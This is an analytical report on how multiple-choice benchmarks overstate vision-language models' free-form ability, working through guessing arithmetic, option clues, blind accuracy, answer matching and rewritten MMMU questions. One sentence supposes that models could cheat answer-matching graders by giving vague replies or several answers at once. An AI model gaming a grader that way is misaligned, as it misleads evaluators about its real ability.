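# Why multiple-choice benchmarks can miss how vision-language models perform in free-form use

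## Two ways of questioning a model about an image

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes images or video together with text and replies in text. People use these models to find information in scanned documents, explain charts, count objects in photographs and turn screenshots of web pages into code, among other things (Laurençon, Tronchon and colleagues, 2024, *What matters when building vision-language models?*). Most recent models combine an image encoder and a language model that engineers first trained separately. The encoder turns the picture into a sequence of vectors, and a connecting layer converts these into the form the language model uses for words. The language model then processes picture and text as one sequence and writes its reply piece by piece.

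Developers compare vision-language models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with recorded answers. A multiple-choice question comes with a short list of options, and the model must pick one; the wrong options are called distractors. An open-ended question has no options, and the model answers in its own words. Users nearly always ask open-ended questions, but many of the best-known benchmarks are multiple-choice, so it matters how well multiple-choice scores predict the quality of free-form replies. They may predict it poorly because the options are extra text in the input, which the language model can use even when it has got little out of the image.

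### One table, three questions

Laurençon, Tronchon and colleagues built a model called Idefics2 and published a sample conversation with it about an image of a company's accounts for 2014 and 2015. The table in the image lists long-term debt of 16,152 in 2014 and 19,260 in 2015. A tester could ask the model for the 2015 figure in three ways.

In multiple-choice form, the question might be "What was the long-term debt in 2015?", followed by (A) 16,152, (B) 19,260, (C) 41,346 and (D) 42,332. The wrong options are the previous year's debt and the two entries for net fixed assets. The model has to recognise the right figure among the four, and a few lines of code can mark the reply by checking the letter. A model that misreads the cell as 19,250 will probably still pick B, because no other option is close.

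Without the list of options, the model has to produce the number itself, so it loses the mark if it misreads the digit. The marker compares the reply with a reference answer, the answer recorded as correct. If the comparison is character by character, "19,260" passes but "19.26 thousand" fails. A less strict method uses a model judge, a language model that marks or compares free-form replies. Using the judge to decide whether a reply means the same as the reference answer is called answer matching.

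The request in the published sample is of a third kind. The user supposes that interest expense in 2024 is twice its 2014 level and that long-term debt is 10% above its 2015 level, and asks for the combined total. Idefics2 took 630 and 19,260 from the table, calculated 1,260 and 21,186, and added them to get 22,446, showing each step. Besides reading and calculating, answering such a request involves choosing whether to show the working, whether to point out that the growth figures are the user's assumptions, and when to stop, so no single wording is the correct reply. One way to grade replies is to show people two anonymous ones and have them vote for the better one. A rating estimated from many such votes is called an arena score. Another way is to use a rubric, a checklist of separate statements that the reply must satisfy, each marked true or false. For this request, a rubric might include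 "gives 1,260 as the interest expense" and "reaches a total of 22,446".

### How options became the usual format

The field began with both formats. *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) offered every question as an open-ended task and as a multiple-choice task. Its dataset has over 760,000 questions, three for each of 204,721 photographs and 50,000 clip-art scenes, and ten people answered each question.

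Their rule for marking open answers was

accuracy = min(n / 3, 1),

where n is the number of people, out of the ten, who gave exactly the model's answer. Before comparing, the marking program put everything in lower case, turned number words into digits and removed punctuation and articles. Suppose six people described a wall as "white", three as "off-white" and one as "tan". A model that answers "white" or "off-white" gets full marks, "tan" gets a third, and "cream" gets nothing, though "cream" may be as good a description as the others. Agrawal and colleagues knew that several answers could be right (white, tan and off-white is their own example), which is why they collected ten. They turned down looser measures of word similarity because those tend to group words like "left" and "right" together. Exact matching was workable at the time because 89.32% of the answers were a single word,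 and the instructions to the human answerers had asked for "a brief phrase and not a complete sentence".

The multiple-choice version gave the model 18 candidate answers. Three of the wrong ones came from people who had answered the question without seeing the image, so that common sense alone would not be enough. Ten were the most popular answers in the dataset, such as "yes", "no", "2" and "white". These were meant to hide the type of question, since "yes" and "no" in the list would otherwise reveal a yes-or-no question. Correct answers to randomly chosen other questions filled the remaining places. The first large benchmark was therefore already designed on the assumption that a model could exploit the list of options. A common check for this is blind accuracy, the score a model gets when the tester withholds the image.

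The 2016 survey *Visual Question Answering* gave arguments for and against multiple-choice evaluation. Open answers of several words are hard to evaluate, and if the alternatives are difficult enough, a developer can test a system with options and then use it without them. But the task can shrink to working out which candidate is correct, which need not involve answering the question. As evidence, the survey cited a system tested on Visual7W, another multiple-choice dataset. One variant received only the candidate answers, yet it rivalled baseline systems that used both the image and the question. This shows a serious flaw in Visual7W's distractors, but not that every set of options gives away the answer as easily. The survey itself concluded only that multiple choice can be an important ingredient but is not sufficient alone.

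The deciding reason for the move to multiple choice was that exact matching worked less well once models wrote fluent sentences. A test that expected one or two words began to measure how models phrased their answers. *Building and better understanding vision-language models* (Laurençon, Marafioti and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with VQAv2, a later dataset of the same type. Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra scored 77.8 on it and OpenAI's GPT-4V scored 77.2. Two far smaller models scored higher: MM1-3B-Chat with 82.0 and moondream2, which has only 1.9 billion parameters, with 79.4. Both small models had been trained on part of VQAv2, which presumably taught them something about the questions as well as the expected phrasing, so wording may not account for the whole difference. Still, it is hard to believe that moondream2 understood photographs better than GPT-4V did.

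There were two solutions. One was to have a language model mark the replies, as the LAVE metric does. The model is given the question, the reference answer and the reply, and assesses whether the reply is correct. The other was to ask for the letter of a multiple-choice option, which is easy to mark and leaves little room for dispute. MMBench (questions on 20 different abilities, from locating objects to social reasoning), MMMU (college-level questions from six broad disciplines) and MMStar (1,500 questions chosen because they need the image) all used this second method.

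Even letter answers can sometimes be hard to extract automatically. *PEAR* (2026), which presents a training method for vision-language models, reports that the default rule-based marker for MMMU could not extract a valid answer from a small subset of replies because of their formatting. Some newer benchmarks use both rules and a language model. *MMBU* (2026), a biomedical test, applies fixed extraction rules to closed answers and the language model Qwen3-32B to open ones.

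### What developers publish in 2026

The largest developers have recently stopped including these tests in their launch announcements. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated September 1, has four tests under its multimodal heading, and none is multiple-choice. In Chartography, the model reads values off specialist charts, and any answer within a range that experts set for that chart is accepted. In BenchCAD, it writes code that reproduces a three-dimensional part. In OSWorld 2.0, it operates a computer from screenshots. In GDP.pdf, it does professional tasks about long documents, and its replies are graded against a rubric. The launch tables of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* also include BenchCAD, along with ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of finding items on a screen. Google DeepMind lists Chartography and Blueprint-Bench 2 under multimodal understanding for Gemini 4. None of the three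 developers' lists includes MMMU or its harder successor, MMMU-Pro.

The change is recent. In March 2026, Google DeepMind's *Model Evaluation* (2026) for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite still linked to MMMU-Pro results. In August, a comparison of published scores, *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), cited 88.8 on MMMU and 84.6 on MMMU-Pro for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The most likely reason for dropping the benchmarks is saturation, meaning that the best scores are so close together near the top that the test no longer separates the models. Vals AI's *MMMU Pro* page, where Claude Fable 5.1 ranks first with 90.64%, gives this reason for no longer running the test on new releases. Artificial Analysis, another independent tester, still runs it, and the top three entries on its *MMMU-Pro Benchmark* page score 89%, 89% and 88%.

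Claude Fable 5.1 scored 42.6% on Chartography without tools, compared with 90.64% on the multiple-choice test. The two tests differ in subject and difficulty as well as format, so the gap can't be attributed to the missing answer options. Isolating the effect of format requires asking the same questions with and without answer options.

Researchers still use multiple-choice tests. *PEAR* reports results on MMMU and MMStar, and *Test-Time Latent Computation to Improve Visual Perception in Multimodal Large Language Models* (November 2026) uses MMStar alongside yes-or-no questions and a test with judged free-form answers.

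### What guessing does to scores and rankings

Some of the difference between the formats is plain luck, and simple arithmetic gives its size. Say that a model "knows" an answer if it would produce it unaided, and let p be the share of questions it knows. On the rest it picks at random among K options. Random picking alone earns 1/K, the chance rate, so the expected score is

score = p + (1 − p)/K.

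With p = 0.40 and K = 4, this comes to 0.40 + 0.15 = 0.55, so a model that can answer 40% of the questions scores 55%. Its format gap, which is its multiple-choice accuracy minus its open-ended accuracy on the same or matched questions, is 15 percentage points, all of it due to lucky guesses. Solving the formula for p gives p = (K × score − 1)/(K − 1), which recovers the 0.40 from the score.

Guessing raises the scores of weak models most, and at p = 0.90 it adds only 2.5 points. Two models that answer 40% and 60% of questions correctly without options would score 55% and 70% with them, so the difference between them shrinks from 20 points to 15. Their order stays the same because, under this formula, the score rises whenever p does. If uniform guessing were the only difference between the two formats, multiple choice would inflate scores and narrow the gaps between models but still rank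 them correctly.

A ranking can reverse only if the models differ in how they handle questions they can't answer. Suppose model A can answer 50% of the questions and guesses at random on the rest. Model B can answer only 45%, but on every remaining question it can rule out two of the four options and guesses between the other two.

| | Knows the answer | Options left on the rest | Score with options | Score without options |
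|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 4 | 50 + 50/4 = 62.5% | 50% |
| Model B | 45% | 2 | 45 + 55/2 = 72.5% | 45% |

B scores ten points higher than A with answer options and five points lower without them. Elimination is a large advantage. With options, a model as good as B at eliminating wrong answers would outscore A if it knew more than 25% of the answers.

Whether B deserves its win depends on how it eliminates options. In the accounts table, a model that finds the row for long-term debt but mixes up the years can discard both figures for fixed assets. It has gained partial knowledge from the image, but an open question marked right or wrong gives no credit for that. A model might also discard options because they look odd next to the others, without using the image, and a test of blind accuracy would catch some of these cases. Either way, someone who asks an open question and needs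 the right figure gets it from A half the time and from B a little less often.

The formula gives a baseline, but real models can score above or below it. A distractor that matches a common mistake can push a model's score below what blind guessing would achieve. Seeing the right answer among the options can also help a model that would not have produced it unaided. Circular evaluation can make lucky guesses rarer by asking a question once for each rotation of its options and giving credit only if every answer is right. In open-ended questioning, a strict marker who rejects good answers in unfamiliar wording widens the measured gap for reasons unrelated to the options.

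Researchers compare whole rankings with rank correlation, a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely two tests agree on the order of models. This report uses Spearman's version. Identical orders give 1 and exactly opposite orders give −1, as with A and B. If two tests rank five models in the same order except that the first two are swapped, the correlation is 0.9. With twenty models, the same swap leaves it above 0.99, so two tests can have a very high correlation and still disagree about which model is best.

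## Science diagrams with the options removed

In January 2026, DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation (selecting and cleaning its customers' training data), published *Discriminative, Faithful, and Efficient VLM Evaluations* (Joshi, Yin and colleagues, 2026), which compares the same models on the same questions with and without answer options. The comparison uses AI2D, a set of questions about school science diagrams such as food webs and life cycles. Each question normally comes with four options. AIMS's *AI2D_TEST*, a Stanford record of the test, holds 770,916 responses from 254 models to the test's 3,088 questions and lists the test as saturated.

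Joshi and colleagues tested 27 models on AI2D, first in its usual multiple-choice form and then with the options removed. In the second test, the models replied in their own words, and the language model Qwen3-30B judged whether each reply meant the same as the correct option. Average accuracy fell from 77.56% to 40.53%, a format gap of 37 points. The models are small by current standards, with roughly 1 to 10 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and most belong to the Qwen and InternVL families.

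### How much of the gap is luck

The guessing formula from the previous section gives the share that luck can explain. It is linear in p, so it works for an average over 27 models as well as for a single one. With p = 0.405 and four options,

score = 0.405 + 0.595/4 = 0.554.

Random guessing would therefore lift the average from 40.5% to about 55%. The models scored 77.6%, so some 22 points need another explanation.

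Without options, the models got an average of 59.5% of questions wrong. With options, they got about 62% of these right (37.0 divided by 59.5). Random picking would give 25%, and always ruling out two of the four options before guessing would give 50%. The 62% figure assumes that showing the options never turned a right answer into a wrong one. If it sometimes did, the true rate is higher.

Partial knowledge of the diagrams probably explains some of the drop in scores, and the wording of the options may also reveal some answers. But some of the replies marked wrong may have been good. Suppose a question about a food web asks what would happen if the snakes died out, and the correct option is "the mice would increase". A model that replies "the hawks would have less to eat" may be right about the diagram, but its reply doesn't mean the same as the reference answer.

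Joshi and colleagues checked for faulty questions by having OpenAI's GPT-5.2 review the 342 AI2D questions that all 27 models failed. It looked for ambiguity, wrong reference answers and blurry images, and rejected 131 questions, or 4.2% of the test. These could account for at most about four points of the gap. But because the review covered only questions that every model failed, it excluded any question on which the marker rejected twenty good replies and accepted one.

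The test conditions may also have lowered some models' scores. On the original diagram and table datasets combined, the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL-Instruct scored 33.5%, while the 4-billion-parameter version scored 51.9%. It would be odd for the larger model to be that much worse at reading diagrams. The paper does not explain the result, but one possible cause is the limit of 4,096 tokens (word pieces) per reply, which would cut off longer replies.

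### Whether stronger models close the gap

The paper makes two statements about the best models that are hard to reconcile. Joshi and colleagues write in their description of the experiment that models above 80% on the multiple-choice version show "tighter convergence" between their two scores, while weaker models drop sharply. But they report in the introduction that the strongest multiple-choice model lost nearly 35 points, only about two points less than the average loss. The guessing formula predicts a loss of no more than 7 points for a model that scores at least 80%.

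Both statements can be true if the top model is an exception and other strong models lost much less. In that case, some of those models must have overtaken it once the options were removed, changing the ranking at the top. That would matter more than the average drop, but the paper gives the individual AI2D scores only as points on a chart and reports no rank correlation between the two formats. The abstract also reports drops of "up to 35%", which can't be the maximum if the average drop was 37 points.

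The printed numbers are evidence of a large loss for small models in general, including the best of them. They don't show that the loss shrinks as models improve, and they don't directly measure the loss for the much larger models that people mostly use in late 2026.

Even a high rank correlation would not have been conclusive. Joshi and colleagues point out that when a group includes models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, almost any set of questions will put them in roughly the right order. The harder test is whether two formats rank models of similar strength in the same order.

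DatologyAI has a commercial interest in the paper's argument that benchmarks need the same kind of cleaning as training data, because the company sells that service. The paper introduces DatBench, a cleaned collection drawn from 33 existing datasets. DatologyAI's *20/20 Vision Language Models* then uses DatBench to measure the effect of the company's curation, and reports a gain of 11.3 points for a model with 2 billion parameters. The same post reports a gain of 11.7 points on 20 public benchmarks, so DatBench doesn't seem to favour the company's own product. The paper's claims about how bad the existing tests are deserve more caution because of the company's interest.

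### Can a language model mark the replies?

The AI2D result depends on Qwen3-30B marking replies correctly. Joshi and colleagues took the marking method, answer matching, from *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025). The marking model doesn't need subject knowledge, because it only has to recognise a paraphrase of the reference answer. A judge without a reference answer has to work out whether the reply is correct, which can be as hard as answering the question.

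Chandak and colleagues first tested the method on competition mathematics, where a rule-based program can check the answers. They compared several ways of scoring one model, Qwen2.5-7B, and measured how well each agreed with the program question by question. Their measure was Scott's π, which corrects for agreement by chance:

π = (A − E)/(1 − E),

where A is the share of questions on which the two markings agree and E is the share on which they would agree by luck. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0.

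| Way of scoring | Scott's π |
|---|---|
| Answer matching by DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters) | 0.98 |
| Answer matching by a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as judge, without the reference answer | 0.72 |
| Each option shown separately, to be accepted or rejected | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |

A tiny model given the reference answer graded responses far better than a huge model without it. In the last row, Qwen2.5-7B's multiple-choice results were a poor guide to whether it could solve the same problems without options, and in 85% of the disagreements it got the problem right only with the options. In the row above, showing the options one at a time gave an average score of about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching. But the two methods often counted different questions as correct, so a format can get the average right and still misjudge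 which problems the model can solve.

There was no program to check ordinary-language answers against, so people graded them. They graded 800 replies on each of two text-only tests, MMLU-Pro (ten-option questions from many subjects) and GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science), using web search and calculators and taking over a minute per reply on average. Given a reference answer, Qwen3 models as small as 4 billion parameters agreed with the human graders nearly as well as two graders agreed with each other, and larger models matched that level. Judges without a reference answer did worse, and more than 80% of the strongest one's errors were wrong replies marked correct.

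This makes it unlikely that Qwen3-30B often misread a paraphrase on AI2D. But it doesn't address the food-web problem, because the human markers also compared replies with the reference answer. Chandak and colleagues avoided that problem by reporting results only for questions that both markers considered specific enough and that had a single right answer. The filter removed more than half of the questions, since many lose their meaning without the options. Joshi and colleagues kept a few whole datasets in multiple-choice form for the same reason, and used circular evaluation to score "which of the following" questions. They report no human check of the AI2D marking.

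Rankings also changed when 17 language models had to write their own answers to the filtered questions. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku were among those that rose, while R1-Distill Llama 70B fell sharply on MMLU-Pro and WizardLM 2 fell sharply on GPQA-Diamond. Chandak and colleagues suggest that developers had tuned the rising models for chat, which is plausible but untested. Scores on GPQA-Diamond dropped by more than 20% across the models, and the best model scored only 60%.

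Answer matching cost no more in total than multiple choice, even with a large model as marker, because models wrote longer replies to multiple-choice questions. They often solved the problem first and started again if their result was not among the options. A more serious worry is that models could cheat by giving vague replies, or several answers at once, to raise the chance of a match. Chandak and colleagues did not test this, but they suggest publishing multiple-choice scores as well, so that a model that does well only under answer matching would look suspicious.

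### Answering from the options alone

Chandak and colleagues also tested how well a model can answer from the options alone. They trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct option without seeing the question. On MMMU-Pro, it reached 51% accuracy without the question or the image, compared with 10% for random guessing among ten options.

That figure may be too high. MMMU-Pro includes each question twice, once with the text typed out and once as a screenshot, and Chandak and colleagues pooled the two versions. For datasets without a separate training portion, they trained the classifier on a random half of the test and scored it on the other half. The same question's options could therefore have appeared in both halves, and the classifier could have memorized the answer. On MMLU-Pro, which doesn't have this duplication, the classifier reached 41%, again with a chance rate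 of 10%.

The likely cause is the way test makers produce wrong options. The original MMLU has four options per question, mostly from human exams, and the classifier reached 39% on it against a chance rate of 25%. MMLU-Pro expanded the four options to ten with wrong answers written by GPT-4 Turbo, which can differ from the original options in length, tone or precision. The added options lowered the chance rate but gave the classifier more clues to the correct answer.

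None of this proves that models use such clues in an ordinary test. Without the special training, Qwen3-4B scored 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. A model that also sees the question may answer it without using the clues. Chandak and colleagues did not try the experiment on AI2D, so it isn't known how many of the 22 unexplained points come from clues in the options.

### Questions that need no image

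Deleting the options removes those clues, but a model may still be able to answer from the question alone. Blind accuracy, the score without the image, measures how often this happens. Joshi and colleagues tested all 27 models without images on every dataset in their collection and found three kinds of question that models could still answer. Some ask for general knowledge, such as an AI2D question about the number of stages in a mosquito's development. Others have a predictable answer, such as white for the colour of a toilet. The third kind contains all the information needed to answer it, such as a puzzle about how often the digit 2 occurs in the numbers from 1 to 30.

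DatBench filters out questions that can be answered without the image. The filter removed 158,841 of the 220,413 questions (72%) in its "general" category, and the paper concludes that over 70% of the category doesn't require the image. Nearly all of these questions (214,354 before filtering) come from VQA-v2, which is open-ended, so the worst case of blind answering in the collection occurs mostly on questions without answer options.

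The 72% is easy to misread, though. For VQA-v2, Joshi and colleagues discarded a question if even one of the 27 models got it right blind. Suppose each model had only a 5% chance of hitting the answer, independently of the others. At least one would succeed on

1 − 0.95²⁷ = 0.75,

or 75% of the questions. Real models tend to make the same guesses, so their individual success rate must have been higher than 5%, and many VQA-v2 questions need only a yes or a no. Still, the figure describes what 27 attempts can achieve together, and any single model's blind accuracy may be far lower. For multiple-choice questions the rule would have been useless, because 27 random guessers would almost always include a lucky one. There the filter tolerated more blind successes, with a threshold of five models for AI2D and six for MMMU-Pro.

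Withholding the image lowered the models' average score by 60.2 points on counting questions but only 13.0 on mathematics and 14.9 on spatial reasoning. A small drop can mean that the models could answer from the text alone, or that they did badly even with the image. Spatial reasoning scores were low even with the image, so the second explanation probably accounts for much of the small drop there.

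### Counting blocks in both formats

An experiment from October 2026 combined the two checks, removing the options and removing the images. Researchers generated 100 objects, each built from 10 to 15 cubes, and showed twelve downloadable models two views of each object. The models had to count the cubes, either by giving a number or by picking from five options. Every answer is a whole number, so strict marking or ambiguous wording can't explain a difference between the formats.

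On average, accuracy was 39 points higher with options, close to the AI2D gap. Guessing among five options would be right 20% of the time, which can't explain so large a gain. But the researchers had deliberately listed the options in order of size and always put the correct number third. They then repeated the test without images on three of the models.

| Model | Options, with images | Options, no images | Open, with images | Open, no images |
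|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 91.8% | 56.0% | 39.8% | 0.0% |
| Gemma4-31B | 78.0% | 100.0% | 35.0% | 0.0% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 80.0% | 86.8% | 22.2% | 34.0% |

Without the images, Gemma4-31B chose the middle option every time and got full marks. With them it scored 22 points less, presumably because its interpretation of the images sometimes led it to choose another option. Qwen3.5-27B did use the images, which raised its multiple-choice score by 36 points. It may often have roughly estimated the number and picked the nearest option. The 39-point average therefore reflects both partial knowledge and a habit of choosing the middle option, in proportions that differ between models. Most published tests shuffle their options, so this problem is rarer in practice, but the experiment shows that a large format gap can arise even when the options add no information about the image.

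The open version also had a flaw. When GLM-4.6V-Flash received no images, it answered "10" to every question. Since 34 of the 100 objects had exactly ten cubes, it scored 34%, nearly twelve points higher than with the images.

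## College exam questions rewritten as open questions

Some questions, such as "Which of the following statements is true?", can't be answered without their options. Chandak and colleagues had to discard more than half of their questions for reasons like this. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) tried rewriting such questions instead. Their system, ReVeL (Rewrite and Verify by LLM), uses a language model to turn each multiple-choice question into one that can be answered without options and that a program can usually mark. They released the paper in November 2025, and it appeared in 2026 at CVPR, a large computer vision conference.

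The best known of the four benchmarks that Liu and colleagues rewrote is *MMMU* (Yue, Ni and colleagues, 2023), which contains 11,500 college-level problems from 30 subjects. Liu and colleagues used its validation set of 900 questions.

### Questions that need their options

Before rewriting any questions, Liu and colleagues measured how many would still work with the options deleted. A language model filtered the questions in two stages. It first rejected those that refer to the options, ask for an opinion or give too little context. For the rest, it listed every reasonable answer based on the image and the question alone, and rejected the question if two of those answers differed in substance. Of the 900 MMMU questions, 397 (44.1%) passed. On MMLU-Pro, the text-only test with ten options, 48.9% of a sample of 1,000 passed. People checked some of the filter's MMMU decisions and found error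 rates of about 2% for both wrongly passed and wrongly rejected questions.

One of the rejected questions reads "Ammonia is" and has the options "an elementary substance" and "a compound". Without those options, "a gas" and "a base" are also good answers. Another asks what the painter Georges Seurat wanted to achieve in his "Divisionist" paintings. Its options include enlivening pictures with scientific theories of colour and developing a personal style made of small dots. A sensible open reply might mention both.

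Teachers have long considered such questions badly written. *The impact of item-writing flaws and item complexity on examination item difficulty* cites expert advice that a question should be a complete sentence, so that a student can work out an answer before looking at the options. By that standard, many of MMMU's questions are badly written for human students too.

Adding options to open questions avoids this problem, because a question written without options can't depend on them. Liu and colleagues took SimpleQA, a text-only test of short factual questions, and added five wrong options to each question. The small model Qwen3-4B rose from 3% to 34%, while guessing among the six options on the questions it had missed would have raised it only to 19%. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 49% to 77%, compared with 57.5% from guessing. They also report gains beyond guessing on VisualSimpleQA, a similar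 test with images. However, GPT-4.1 helped write the wrong options, and model-written options can contain clues to the right answer, so better options might have produced smaller gains.

### Four kinds of rewritten question

ReVeL sorts the questions by the kind of answer they need and rewrites each kind differently. Here is one of the paper's examples of each kind, with its share of MMMU questions.

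| Kind | Question after rewriting | Accepted answer | Share of MMMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric | Find a refrigeration cycle's coefficient of performance and its power use in kilowatts | 4.87, 30.8 | 31.3% |
| Keyword | Who manufactured the vehicle in the picture? | BMW, or Bayerische Motoren Werke | 33.5% |
| Open answer | Goya created this work while holding what professional position? | Court painter to the king of Spain | 17.0% |
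| True/false on each option | Judge each of five statements about how a car is moving | True, False, False, False, False | 18.2% |

Numeric questions specify the units and format of the answer so that a program can compare the numbers. For keyword questions, the language model lists acceptable synonyms in advance. Only open answers need a model judge, and simple rules can grade the other 83% of the MMMU questions. Questions that don't work without their options become true/false lists, with each option kept in the prompt as a separate statement. About a fifth of the "open" MMMU score therefore comes from questions that aren't open-ended.

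Liu and colleagues checked the marking on 600 replies from three models. Their mixture of rules and a judge marked 98.5% of the replies correctly, against 97.3% for GPT-4.1 mini judging everything, a difference of about seven replies. The mixture also accepted only 0.3% of wrong replies, while GPT-4.1 mini alone accepted 2.0%.

On MMMU alone, the judge did slightly better than the rules, with 97.3% against 96.0%. The rules missed 6.8% of the correct replies, often because the same answer can be written in many ways. A range of values, for example, can be written with a dash, a tilde or the word "to". At that rate, a model that answered 60% of the questions correctly would score about 56%. Strict marking therefore adds a few points to the format gap on MMMU but can't account for most of it.

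### How far the scores fell

GPT-5 scored 79.2% on the original MMMU questions and 59.5% on the rewritten ones. Qwen3-VL-8B, a much smaller model that anyone can download, fell from 68.5% to 46.5%, and GPT-4.1 mini fell from 65.3% to 51.6%. Across the 14 models that Liu and colleagues tested but did not train, the average drop was 19.5 points, about half the drop on AI2D. The drops ranged from 11.9 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 27.9 for InternVL3-8B, so the abstract's "up to 20 percentage points" understates the largest drop.

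Lucky guesses explain much of the drop. With four options per question, guessing at random on the questions it missed would lift GPT-5 from 59.5% to 69.6%, recovering half of the drop. It would lift GPT-4.1 mini from 51.6% to 63.7%, recovering nearly all of it. These figures are approximate because not every question has four options. According to the survey *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), MMMU already contains some open-ended questions.

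The rest of the gap is harder to interpret, because rewriting a question changes more than whether it has options. Judging every statement in a list is harder than picking the best one. A model that judges each statement correctly 90% of the time would get all four right about 66% of the time (0.9⁴), if its errors were independent. With multiple choice, it can be unsure about three statements and still answer correctly, as long as it rates the fourth, correct one as more likely.

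People also find these true/false lists harder. Couch, Hubbard and Brassil (2018), in *Multiple–True–False Questions Reveal the Limits of the Multiple–Choice Format*, gave similar groups of biology students the same statements as multiple-choice questions and as true/false lists. Hildenbrand and Wiley (2025), in *Supporting comprehension*, report that 67% of answers in that experiment were right when students picked one statement out of four, and 36% when they had to judge all four. Couch and colleagues concluded that nearly half of the students who picked the right option probably misunderstood at least one of the others. If models lost the same 31 points on the 18.2% of MMMU questions that became true/false lists, that alone would lower their total score by 5.6 points.

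The difficulty comes from the all-or-nothing marking, since true/false judgements can help a model that uses them as steps towards a single answer. In *Binary Verification for Zero-Shot Vision*, Hu and Liu (2026) turned open questions about images into options and then into separate true/false checks, and combined the results to choose an answer. Accuracy improved on all their tasks.

Liu and colleagues suggest that models also score low on these lists because they say "true" too readily. Depending on the model, between 63% and 86% of wrong answers marked more than one statement as true. But an unbiased model would produce similar figures. When one of four statements is true, there are four possible single mistakes, and three of them are marking a false statement as true. We would therefore expect about 75% even without any preference for "true", and more with longer lists. Hildenbrand and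 Wiley describe this kind of bias in people, but these figures are poor evidence that the models share it.

Rewriting can also make a question easier. The Goya question originally read "Goya created this work while", and its options included political exile in England and studying antiquity in Rome. Asking instead what "professional position" he held rules out both options.

Such choices affect scores. The paper gives three different open scores on MMMU for Qwen2.5-VL-7B: 33.5% on the 397 filtered questions with their options deleted, 31.9% on the rewritten set of 900, and 21.4% in a training experiment that also used questions without options. The paper describes the questions in that experiment as filtered, but the model's multiple-choice score there, 51.6%, is closer to its score on the full set (51.9%) than on the filtered set (54.4%). If the experiment used all 900 questions with their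 options deleted, the model must have got only about 12% of the unsuitable ones right. Whatever the explanation, the gap between the model's multiple-choice and open scores is 20 points with the rewritten questions and 30 points in the training experiment.

The filtered questions give the cleanest comparison, since they make sense without options and nobody reworded them.

| Model | With options | Options deleted | Open score plus guessing |
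|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 80.9% | 69.5% | 77.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 74.1% | 64.0% | 73.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 63.5% | 40.3% | 55.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 54.4% | 33.5% | 50.1% |

The last column applies the guessing formula with four options. GPT-4.1 did a point better than the formula predicts, and GPT-5 mini and Qwen2.5-VL-7B did about four points better. With only 397 questions, differences that small could be chance. InternVL3-8B did eight points better, which is less likely to be chance. On well-formed questions, lucky guesses account for most of the gap in all four models. For two of them, the gap is also much smaller than on the rewritten set; GPT-5 mini, for example, loses 11.4 points on the well-formed questions and 19.7 on the rewritten ones.

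### What happened to the ranking

A drop in scores matters less to someone choosing a model if the order stays the same. Liu and colleagues don't calculate a rank correlation, but their table of scores is enough to do so. Spearman's formula is

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two places. For the 14 models on MMMU, the squared differences add up to 40, so ρ = 1 − 240/2,730 = 0.91. That looks like close agreement.

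Much of this correlation comes from the wide range of models, though. The same eight models score highest both with options and on the rewritten questions, where a 13-point gap separates them from the other six. Randomly shuffling the order within each group would still give an average correlation of 0.74. Among the top eight alone, the squared rank differences add up to 28, which gives ρ = 1 − 168/504 = 0.67. For the lower six, ρ is 0.66.

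| Model | With options | Rewritten | Place with options | Place when rewritten | Points beyond guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.2% | 59.5% | 1 | 1 | 9.6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 75.2% | 55.5% | 2 | 4 | 8.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.7% | 56.1% | 3 | 3 | 4.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.6% | 57.7% | 4 | 2 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 68.5% | 46.5% | 5 | 8 | 8.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 68.2% | 47.9% | 6 | 7 | 7.3 |
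| InternVL3-78B | 67.7% | 51.5% | 7 | 6 | 4.1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 65.3% | 51.6% | 8 | 5 | 1.6 |

GPT-5 stays first. The order of the models in places two to four reverses, as does the order of those in places five to eight. The last column gives each model's surplus, the part of its multiple-choice score that its rewritten score plus random guessing among four options doesn't predict. Models with a large surplus, such as Qwen3-VL-8B, gained more from the options, or lost more from the rewriting, than models with a small one.

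Some of these swaps may be chance, because a score based on 900 questions is imprecise. The standard error of a score p is √(p(1 − p)/900), or about 1.5 points near 68%. For the difference between two models, it is about 2.2 points if their errors are independent, so a lead of less than about 4 points could easily be luck. The models in places five to eight are within 3.2 points of each other when given answer options, so the multiple-choice test hardly establishes their order. On the rewritten questions, InternVL3-78B and GPT-4.1 mini are a tenth of a point apart, a difference of one question.

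The largest reversal is harder to attribute to chance. Qwen3-VL-8B leads GPT-4.1 mini by 3.2 points on the multiple-choice questions and trails it by 5.1 on the rewritten ones, a swing of 8.3 points. The estimated standard error of that swing is about 3.2 points, but the true value is probably lower because the same questions tend to be hard for both models. Selecting the largest of nine reversals somewhat exaggerates its importance, but chance alone would rarely produce a swing this large between two models chosen in advance.

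The leading model changed on EMMA, another of the four benchmarks, which tests visual reasoning in physics and chemistry. Gemini 2.5 Flash led by 6.4 points when the questions had answer options, but came third after they were rewritten, 2.4 points behind GPT-5. However, half of the rewritten EMMA questions are true/false lists, so the new ranking may reflect how well the models judge statements more than how well they answer freely.

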